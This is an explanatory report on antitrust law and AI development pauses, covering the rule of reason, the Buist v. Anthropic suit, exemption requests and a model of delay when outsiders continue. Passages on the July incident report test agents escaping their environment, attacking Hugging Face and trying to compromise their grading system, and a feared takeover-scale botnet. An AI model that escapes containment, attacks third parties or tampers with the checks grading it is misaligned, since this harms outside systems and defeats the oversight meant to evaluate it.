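# Less restrictive alternatives and the effectiveness of AI pauses that non-signatories can ignore

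## The legal test and the pauses it would be applied to

Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to compete less, unless the agreement serves a legitimate purpose and restrains competition no more than that purpose reasonably requires. In September 2026, the heads of several American companies that build the most capable AI models said publicly that the industry should slow down so that safety work can catch up. Within a week, a group of their customers sued the companies, alleging that they had conspired to do so. An agreement of this kind binds only the companies that make it. Chinese laboratories, developers who publish their models for anyone to download, and American companies that decline to join can all carry on. If they do, the agreement improves safety less than its members hoped, while their customers still wait longer for better products. Whether the agreement is lawful may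 then depend on whether another approach could have achieved the same safety with substantially less harm to competition, which lawyers call a less restrictive alternative.

A pause is an agreement between AI developers to temporarily stop or delay the training, internal use or release of more capable models. Developers that join are signatories, and all others, foreign or domestic, are outsiders.

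### The Sherman Act and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this to cover only unreasonable restraints, because nearly every contract restrains someone and a literal reading would outlaw most commerce. A plaintiff must also prove an agreement, so a laboratory that decides on its own to hold back a model does not violate Section 1.

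Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements between rivals without hearing any justification for them. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has written guidance for companies considering a slowdown agreement, lists price fixing, market allocation, bid rigging and output restrictions as the standard examples. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, a case-by-case inquiry whose modern form comes from *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The inquiry has three steps, and the burden of proof switches sides between them.

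Suppose the three taxi firms in a small town set up a shared telephone line that sends out the nearest free car, and agree to stop taking bookings on their own numbers. A passenger sues. She must first prove that the agreement substantially reduced competition in some market, for example by making fares higher or service worse than they would otherwise have been. If she fails, the case ends. If she succeeds, the burden shifts to the firms to show a procompetitive justification, meaning a benefit that antitrust law accepts as a defence, such as a better product or more output. They might prove that the shared line has cut the average wait from fifteen minutes to six. The passenger must then show that the firms could reasonably have achieved the short waits by means that harm competition substantially less. She wins, despite the real benefit, if she can show that the shared line works just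 as well when each firm also keeps its own number, perhaps by pointing to a town where firms do this.

The firms need not have chosen the least restrictive arrangement possible, only one that is reasonably necessary to its goal. Courts differ in how strictly they compare the restraint with the alternatives. If the plaintiff's alternative fails, some courts, including the federal courts in California, then weigh the restraint's harm directly against its benefit.

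The plaintiff has the burden of proving that a less restrictive alternative existed, so laboratories defending a pause would not have to prove that nothing else could have worked. Their defense would still be difficult because a plaintiff can propose many alternatives. Congress could legislate, each company could slow down under its own policy, or the companies could agree on how to test models without agreeing on when to release them.

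A court might condemn a pause without ever considering the alternatives to it. Suppose the same three taxi firms have no shared line, but agree to keep their cars off the road after midnight because tired drivers crash. Lawyers call that a naked restraint, because no joint activity stands behind it. The ban on separate booking numbers was at least arguably an ancillary restraint, which is one that is subordinate to a legitimate joint activity and helps it work. A pause looks more like the midnight agreement. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it as in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products, and cites the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn output limits per se. Good motives may not help. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court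 applied the per se rule to lawyers who refused court-appointed work until their fees went up, although it was willing to assume that the higher fees had brought poor defendants better representation. There is still some room for argument. In *Board of Regents*, the Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised football games because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its members, though it struck the limit down anyway. Signatories who tied their pause to a joint testing programme could try a similar argument. If it failed, the court would not compare the pause with alternatives. The discussion from here on therefore assumes that the rule of reason applies.

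### What the laboratories have proposed

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop their training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused because, according to Felstead, none was confident that the others would follow. By June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was saying through its research institute that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An antitrust lawyer would find this a striking offer for a market leader to publish, since it depends on what competitors do.

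The proposal that set off the lawsuit came on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons for changing his mind. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, hundreds of them joined the attack, and they tried to compromise the system grading them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with a similar disposition could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

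His plan has three steps. The first, embedded evaluators, would have each company give an outside team, such as the evaluator METR, ongoing access much like an employee's, so that it could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this alone. The second, democratic coordination, would have frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The third, global coordination, would extend the effort to authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a sceptical opinion piece, describes this third step as having four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

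Antitrust law bears mainly on democratic coordination, in which rival companies would set limits on progress together. Holland & Knight observes that embedding evaluators does not require competitors to coordinate, and global coordination would run largely between governments. Under one limit that Holland & Knight sketches, a model that shows a given dangerous ability, such as breaking into software unaided at a certain success rate, would have to pass agreed safety certifications before its developer trained it further or released it. Amodei also suggested limits on inputs, including the computing power used in training and the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

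Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The distinction matters less for Section 1 than for policy, because if companies agree to take longer over their next models, customers still receive those models later than they would have if the companies had kept racing. He writes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use the time well.

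The other chief executives answered quickly and briefly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's reply nor Musk's endorsed the whole plan. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. So the independent evaluators were the only part of Amodei's request that a rival clearly promised, and they raise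 the least antitrust concern.

A working pause would need more than this exchange of posts. The most developed design, which Felstead takes from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, starts with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers, once notified, stop work on similar models. Someone then investigates the dangerous capability and finds a way to contain it, and work resumes when the model meets safety thresholds fixed in advance. The legal exposure depends on how firmly the companies bind themselves:

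| Version of the scheme | What holds it together | Felstead's view of the antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each laboratory decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each laboratory contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | More defensible than a formal agreement, but one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output |
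| Formal agreement | The laboratories commit to one another | Significantly higher, with a risk of per se condemnation |

Commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause hold. Felstead notes that a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A pause with weaker terms is therefore safer in court but probably less effective, even before accounting for what non-signatories do.

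### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September 2026, six days after the essay. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and seek to represent a nationwide class of other paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, in which the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages, the Sherman Act's standard remedy of three times the proven loss.

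The plaintiffs built the case from press reports and the executives' own public statements, without leaked documents or confidential witnesses. They say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance. Stan considers the dispute over an antitrust waiver central to the complaint. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a waiver for certain conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the day after that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that this shows the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They also allege that the coordination began to take shape months before the essay (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit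 Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

The plaintiffs argue that subscribers are harmed because they get less for their money when the main rivals agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", a phrase that appears in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that a month before the suit Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and cited near-weekly releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. His description gives the plaintiffs some support, because consumers lose more when rivals suspend strong competition than when they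 suspend weak competition.

An agreement to slow down looks harder to prove. Altman's promise about evaluators is not a promise to delay a model, and a three-word post is weak evidence of any commitment. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is stronger evidence, but that work on safety may not have included a pause. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged deal delayed some product or made it worse.

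The plaintiffs argue that antitrust law does not let rivals "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the companies' fears are a pretence. Their argument has a strong precedent in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the Supreme Court rejected a public-safety defence of a ban on competitive bidding. Fortune reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or seeking an antitrust exemption. This is not much of a concession, because antitrust law already protects the right to petition the government, but it puts a less restrictive alternative before the court from the outset. If the companies believe that the industry should slow down,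 the plaintiffs can answer that the companies should persuade a public authority to order it.

The reported litigation since then has concerned procedure. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that SpaceXAI tried to split off from the other defendants and arbitrate its part of the dispute, and that the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reports that the judge had denied the company's bid to separate itself by 16 November. A ruling on who litigates together does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything, or whether the agreement was lawful if they did.

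### The requests for an exemption

Companies that fear Section 1 liability can ask the government for an exemption, and AI companies have done so, though accounts differ on how much they want. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in discussions between laboratories but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. A waiver that only allowed companies to talk about safety would not cover a promise to delay a model.

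OpenAI's Lehane said the company needed no antitrust waiver for its discussions with Anthropic and Google. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* adds that antitrust experts and some smaller competitors thought existing doctrine already left room for coordination against catastrophic risk. Several experts pointed to an earlier statement in which the federal antitrust authorities accepted the sharing of cybersecurity information between companies. This is reassuring for laboratories that want to exchange safety findings, but it makes a pause harder to defend, because a plaintiff could argue that lawful information sharing was a less restrictive alternative the laboratories should have tried.

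Ferguson gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's attitude on 15 September, three days after the essay. Speaking for himself and without naming Anthropic, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as CNA's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. He worried that regulation would raise barriers to entry around the established firms, and that an exemption would then free those firms from competing with one another. The administration later replied that the exemption bid amounted to "moat-digging", the phrase in Law360's headline. President Trump had meanwhile used social media to reject the calls for regulation.

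The Buist plaintiffs pointed out in September that Congress had enacted no exemption and that no agency had compelled the companies' conduct. The nearest existing statute, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, guarantees the rule of reason to qualifying joint research ventures and spares them treble damages if they notify the authorities. Holland & Knight thinks it would only partially protect a pacing agreement. The Department of Justice and the FTC have opened a public inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions ask them to protect safety work, Felstead reports. Guidance would help a little, but an agency's promise not to sue does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the Buist subscribers. In November, Amodei turned to principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

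Without an exemption, a pause would have to comply with ordinary law, and its signatories would have to explain what it achieves while other developers continue their work.

### Who stays outside

In the taxi town, a fourth firm that never signed the midnight agreement could keep its cars running, and the tired drivers would work for it instead. A pause among the Buist defendants would not bind three kinds of outsider.

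The Chinese laboratories get the most attention. An agreement among Western companies cannot bind them, and the early reaction from China was hostile. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto. Amodei does not assume that the Chinese laboratories would stop. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insists no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies. It also reports that he supports restrictions on chip exports, protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The New Indian Express finds a tension in his wanting the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. A court would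 probably notice this tension too, because if the safety benefit of a pause depends on export controls that only the government can impose, the signatories cannot claim that their agreement delivers the benefit by itself.

Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. They pose a separate problem because publication is irreversible. A developer that joined a pause could withhold its next model but could not recall copies of those it had already published, and people with those copies could keep improving them without belonging to any company that might sign. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, suggests that open-weight models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the signatories would have a commercial reason to want these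 models restricted. Some developers, such as DeepSeek, are both Chinese and open-weight.

American companies can also decline to join a pause. Amodei acknowledges this in a passage that The American Conservative quotes, where he calls regulation of all US frontier companies the most effective method of pacing because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". That remark would help a plaintiff, since it ranks a public rule above a private agreement on coverage of unwilling companies, where the agreement is weakest. The Buist plaintiffs did not sue Meta, whose frequent releases Ferguson had counted as a sign of healthy competition. New entrants could also decline to join. Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, and Broadband Breakfast reports that he considered this good for competition whatever the number of laboratories.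 Falling costs also mean that more developers would have to agree to a pause.

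## Stating the safety goal so that a court can accept and test it

A court cannot judge whether a pause works, or whether an alternative would work as well, until the signatories have said what the pause is for. Under the rule of reason, they must prove that the pause has a benefit, and the plaintiff's alternative must match that benefit. A goal that the pause clearly achieves may therefore also be one that other measures achieve just as well.

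AI laboratories face a trade-off when they state the safety goal of a pause, because the goals that outsiders cannot defeat are mostly goals that a company can pursue without its rivals. Three taxi firms that agree to keep their cars off the road after midnight face much the same trade-off. If their goal is to have no tired drivers on the town's roads, a fourth firm defeats it by keeping its own cars running. The fourth firm makes no difference if the goal is to stop their own drivers from crashing, but each of the three could then reach the goal by limiting its own drivers' hours, so the agreement looks unnecessary.

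### Four goals and what outsiders do to them

The most ambitious goal is to delay the date at which anyone has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help. Non-signatories can defeat this goal, because a pause delays that date only until the first of them develops the capability. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze on both American and Chinese models, which fits the goal better, but companies cannot conclude that agreement themselves.

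Bellamy objects that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Other critics fear that Chinese laboratories would overtake American ones. The first objection assumes a freeze that binds every developer, which would protect the leaders' position but leave no outsiders to undermine the freeze. The second assumes a freeze that binds only its signatories. Bellamy's institute could then catch up, which would help competition but weaken the delay. A plaintiff could raise both objections but would have trouble making the strongest case for both.

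A more modest goal is to prevent accidents with the signatories' own models, such as the July attack on Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the attack as the first verifiable case of a major laboratory losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation, and adds that about 95 percent of the agents ran an internal OpenAI research model. Non-signatories cannot defeat this goal, because a signatory that has stopped running its riskiest agents will not lose control of them, whatever DeepSeek trains. A court could also test whether a pause serves the goal by comparing how often the signatories' agents escape their test environments before and after the pause. The difficulty is that OpenAI responded to the July incident without waiting for a promise from Anthropic or Google. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns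 from rewards, and work on its next model, Astra.

Signatories could also present the pause as a way to give safety researchers and the people who defend computer systems more time. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of the software tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, that length almost triples in six months, while safety researchers may still be studying the previous generation of systems.

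Outsiders affect the two uses of that time differently. They cannot undo research that the signatories finish during the pause, and they may even benefit from it. But they can shorten the time defenders have. Suppose a signatory's unreleased model finds thousands of flaws in common software, and a one-year pause is meant to let the software's owners repair them. If an outsider releases a model of similar ability after six months, attackers can find the remaining flaws too, and the owners have lost half their time. The pausing scheme of Alaga and Schuett tries to slow outsiders down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that the scheme would have developers withhold research related to the dangerous capability. That protects the defenders, but it may also keep useful safety findings from laboratories outside the scheme.

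The remaining goal is to remove the competitive pressure that makes each signatory cut corners. A company cannot do this alone. Felstead explains that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the Buist plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to a July 2026 statement in which leading laboratories admitted to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety, but they object that the agreement "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability".

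Outsiders can partly defeat this goal. If the signatories are one another's main rivals, an agreement removes most of the competitive pressure at first, but the pressure returns as outsiders come close enough to take customers. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. The legal problem is more serious, because the signatories would have to defend this goal by telling an antitrust court that competition between them is the danger, and the Supreme Court has already rejected an argument of that kind.

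### The engineers and the dentists

It did so in the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from submitting competitive bids, so a customer could not discuss prices with an engineer until after choosing one. The society argued that bidding would lead to inferior engineering work and endanger the public. The trial court struck down the ban without deciding whether that was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that the trial court did not need to.

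The Court first noted that the ban was absolute, covering simple and complicated projects and both sophisticated and inexperienced customers. It then explained that under the rule of reason a defendant can argue only about whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. An industry that believes competition is unsuitable for it must take that argument to Congress. The society's defence therefore weakened its case, because it confirmed that the ban was meant to suppress competition. The Court called the defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It also refused to make an exception for the danger of bad engineering. Congress had assumed that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, and the Court thought that exempting dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

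Although the Court ruled against the society, it accepted that ethical rules can regulate and promote competition, and it said the society could ask the trial court to allow a guideline aimed more closely at deceptively low bids. A rule among AI laboratories against unsupported claims about a model's safety would help customers compare offers, so it would be much closer to what the Court allowed than a rule that slows every model.

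Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to health care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Dental insurers wanted to pay only for the cheapest adequate treatment, so they asked dentists to send x-rays with their claims. A group of fewer than 100 dentists, concentrated around three Indiana communities, forbade its members to send them. The group argued that x-rays alone are a poor basis for diagnosis, so insurers who relied on them would refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court unanimously found this argument "flawed both legally and factually". Legally, the dentists were repeating the engineers' claim that customers who get what they ask for will make dangerous choices. Factually, they had no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed any patient, and only licensed dentists working for the insurers could recommend refusing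 a claim.

Because the dentists' evidence failed, the Court did not have to decide whether concern for patients could justify such an agreement. It wrote only that the dentists would lose even if that concern could count "under some circumstances". Government lawyers had told the Court, in a brief on the U.S. Department of Justice website, that the case did not raise that question. Signatories who want to argue that safety justifies their agreement will need evidence of harm. They have more than the dentists had, since OpenAI's agents did attack Hugging Face.

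The dentists also claimed that the insurers were breaking Indiana's law on unlicensed dentistry. The Court answered that competitors may not collude to stop an unlawful practice, and that pursuing a goal consistent with state policy gives them immunity only if the state actively supervises them. Signatories therefore could not defend a pause simply by arguing that releasing an unsafe model would violate a safety statute. The Court also touched on motive, quoting a speech in which one of the group's founders said, "The name of the game is money." A judge would look for motive in the laboratories' emails and essays too, including Amodei's insistence that no slowdown may let China overtake.

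Lawyers disagree about how much room these decisions leave for noneconomic justifications. The engineers' society, now called NSPE, describes its defeat as a per se condemnation that ignored any noneconomic benefit. The dentists' case does not support that reading, because the Court there cited the engineers' case as an example of its reluctance to condemn professional rules per se. A pause could thus qualify for the rule of reason and still fail for lack of an acceptable justification. Justice Blackmun's concurrence in *Professional Engineers*, which one other justice joined, left open whether the rule of reason, when applied to professions, could ever count benefits other than competition. Federal appeals courts were later more willing to consider such benefits in *Wilk*, about chiropractors, and *Brown University*, about student aid. The Supreme Court has not followed them, and in *NCAA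 v. Alston* (2021) it repeated that it does not relax the Sherman Act for restraints that serve social objectives beyond competition.

### Arguing that safety is a competitive benefit

The signatories would therefore do better to argue that safety is a competitive benefit than to argue that it matters more than competition. The simplest way is to treat safety as part of a product's quality. A business that lets an AI agent work in its systems wants one that will not leave its task and attack a third party, so a pause that leads to safer agents in this sense gives customers a better product.

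But companies are supposed to compete on quality, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks they already do. According to the French technology site Clubic, he argues that consumers will never buy a dangerous product, so a laboratory that neglects safety will fall behind. An agreement would then be unnecessary. If he is wrong because customers do not care about safety, the signatories are deciding for them what they ought to want, as the dentists did. Roger Alford, formerly the second-ranking official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, also warns about quality fixing, in which competitors agree not to improve their products. He was discussing a joint decision not to deploy safety measures, but subscribers could make the same objection to a joint decision not to deploy better models.

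The argument is stronger if customers want safety but cannot judge it. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court accepted that limits on dentists' advertising might help patients who find it hard to compare quality, and it required a fuller inquiry before a court could condemn those limits. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests similar reasoning for a professional body, comparable to the American Medical Association, that would forbid its members to build unsafe AI. The rule would have to correct a market failure, such as customers' ignorance, and could not directly affect price or output. A pause would fail the second condition because it directly affects output. Even for the ban it proposes, the paper claims only a plausible argument that the rule of reason would apply, and it does not predict that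 the ban would survive.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, goes further. Clubic reports his view that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition, and that the ancillary restraints doctrine protects them. His argument depends on counting future output as well as present output. Suppose the signatories' models produce 100 units of value a year, customers would lose 10 units during a pause, and a disaster would shut the market for five years and lose 500. The pause then preserves more output than it loses if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. If the pause makes the signatories' own models 3 points less likely to cause a disaster, but outsiders who win their customers add 2 points of risk, the net reduction is only 1 point and the pause loses more output than it preserves.

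This approach helps the signatories because antitrust law already recognises output as a benefit, the benefit falls in the same market as the harm, and the court has something to test. But nobody can yet estimate these probabilities with the confidence that a trial demands, and the engineers could have made the same argument by saying that collapsing bridges reduce the output of bridges. The appeal to ancillary restraints has a further gap, because it needs a joint project for the pause to serve. John Bergmayer, a lawyer at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks that the laboratories have limited their options by how they phrase things. He suggests that they could have emphasised joint work on safety protocols, with slower releases merely as a consequence.

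Another reply is that AI can harm people who buy nothing from the laboratories. Customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers, so competition for customers may produce too little protection. Felstead thinks a court might therefore treat monitored pauses triggered by failed tests more charitably. The dentists' case gives this argument some support. The Court trusted insurers to consider patients' welfare because insurers compete for the employers and unions that buy cover on patients' behalf. An AI company's customers have no such link to the victims of a runaway agent. The engineers' case is harder to distinguish, because the people who drive over a bridge did not hire the engineer either, but the Court refused to accept their safety as a defence.

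Antitrust experts disagree about whether an agreed safety slowdown needs special protection. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from some of them. One wrote that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts and agencies from offsetting competitive harm with other kinds of benefit, and that accepting safety as a justification would invite arguments for many other social aims. Another thought the ordinary rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

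### Benefits that fall outside the market

A court may reject even the right kind of benefit if it falls in a different market from the harm. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second- and third-largest banks in Philadelphia wanted to merge. They argued that a larger bank could compete better with New York banks for big loans. The Supreme Court held that more competition in one market could not justify less competition in another. A subscriber could cite that decision against a pause, because the harm falls on people who pay for AI models, while much of the benefit goes to hospitals, banks and software users who may never have bought one.

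It is uncertain how far the decision applies beyond mergers. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition "in any line of commerce", which suggests that harm in a single market is enough. Section 1 of the Sherman Act has no such phrase. The Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Topco Associates* (1972), a Section 1 case about supermarkets that divided up territories, but there it applied the per se rule.

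Lower courts have since disagreed. In the litigation that became *Alston*, the federal appeals court for California weighed a benefit to viewers of college sport against harm to the athletes, although one of its judges objected. The Supreme Court noted the objection but left it undecided because the parties had not pursued it. The federal appeals court in Chicago took the opposite view in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023), refusing to let benefits to restaurant customers justify harm to workers. Merger reviews have been unsettled too. Bloomberg Law's *The Unlikely Role of Labor Markets in Merger Antitrust Review* gives the example of a deal that is good for viewers of mixed martial arts but bad for the fighters. The agencies had issued no guidance on such a deal when they began to consider labour markets.

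The Buist defendants are in a California court, where the law on this point is more favourable to them. That may not help them much, because the dispute over *Philadelphia National Bank* is about whether more competition in a second market can count. Fewer attacks on hospitals would not be more competition in any market, so the signatories would also have to overcome *Professional Engineers*. The goal of preventing accidents with their own models gives them the best chance, because their customers also gain an agent that keeps to its instructions. Giving defenders time to repair software mostly helps people outside the market.

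### Too broad and too narrow

If the signatories tell the court that their pause exists to protect humanity from dangerous AI, a judge could hardly dispute the aim, but the plaintiffs could show that the pause doesn't achieve it by pointing to a single capable developer outside the agreement. No agreement among four companies could achieve that aim, whatever its terms. Such a broad goal also makes it harder for the signatories to defend the pause against alternatives, because any measure that covers more developers will look like a better way to protect humanity.

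The signatories might instead say their goal is that no signatory trains a more capable model before next June. That goal only restates the pause, so the pause achieves it perfectly whatever outsiders do, and no alternative can match it. The engineers could similarly have said that their goal was to have no competitive bids. In *Alston* the Supreme Court warned that a party cannot escape Section 1 by relabelling its restraint as a product, and a judge would probably treat a restraint relabelled as a goal the same way. The signatories would still have to tell the judge what the delay until June is for.

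A usable goal specifies the harm, whose models might cause it, and a measure that could show failure. For example, the signatories might say that they want to stop their own agents from attacking outside systems, and that they will pause work on any model that fails an independent containment test until it passes. Outsiders could not defeat that goal, and a court could check it against the evaluators' records. It is also closer to the narrower guideline that the Supreme Court let the engineers seek. But it would justify pausing work only on the models that fail, and the signatories would have to explain why each company could not apply the test alone. If they also want credit for giving defenders time to repair their systems, they will have to show how long outsiders would take to catch up.

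## How much delay a pause buys when outsiders continue

The time outsiders would take to catch up depends on how far behind they are when a pause begins and how fast they move while it lasts. The simple model below estimates the delay from those two quantities. It is an illustration made for this report, not a published result.

### A simple model of delay

Let P be the length of the pause in months, and let g be the outsiders' lag, the number of months by which their best model trails the signatories' best. Let r be the outsiders' speed during the pause, as a fraction of the frontier's normal pace. If r is 0.5, outsiders make half a month of normal progress every month.

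During the pause, the signatories stand still while the outsiders make rP months of progress. If rP is no more than g, the outsiders have not passed the signatories by the end, so nobody has anything better than what existed at the start, and the pause has delayed the world's best capability by the full P months. If rP is more than g, the outsiders have overtaken the signatories, and the best model in the world is rP - g months ahead of where the frontier stood at the start. Without the pause it would have been P months ahead, so the delay is P - (rP - g), or g + (1 - r)P. In either case the signatories' remaining lead is g - rP, and a negative number means they now trail.

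| Pause (P) | Lag (g) | Outsiders' speed (r) | Delay to the world's best capability | Signatories at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | 1 | 4 months | 2 months behind |
| 6 months | 4 months | 0.5 | 6 months | 1 month ahead |
| 12 months | 4 months | 1 | 4 months | 8 months behind |
| 12 months | 4 months | 0.5 | 10 months | 2 months behind |

If outsiders keep to the normal pace, six-month and twelve-month pauses both produce a four-month delay, but the longer pause leaves the signatories six months further behind. If outsiders move at half the normal pace, each month of pause adds a full month of delay until the outsiders draw level in the eighth month. Each month of pause after that adds half a month.

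If several outsiders continue, the length of the delay depends on how soon the first of them reaches the signatories' level. That length matters most if the signatories claim the pause is holding back a dangerous capability or giving defenders time.

### How far behind the outsiders are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number. On that index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, which is the g of 4 in the table.

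Four months may underestimate the delay. The average gap in scores over the same period was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. The two results can differ this much because closed models improve in jumps. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. A closed model had passed that score five months earlier, with 153.5, and by the end of April the best closed model scored above 159. A lag in dates measures only how long ago closed models reached the outsider's current score. The developer yaroslavvb (2026) gives the same warning about a similar calculation on another index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* To overtake paused signatories, an outsider must close the whole gap to their best model, which would take seven or eight months at the pace of those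 releases.

The estimated lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by roughly 4 to 6 months on those with public data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the lag on private benchmarks is probably more accurate.

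Most estimates put Chinese laboratories, whether or not they publish their models, six to nine months behind American ones. Epoch AI puts their average lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Amodei, who has a stake in the debate, wrote in November that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. His figure describes the upper end of the range.

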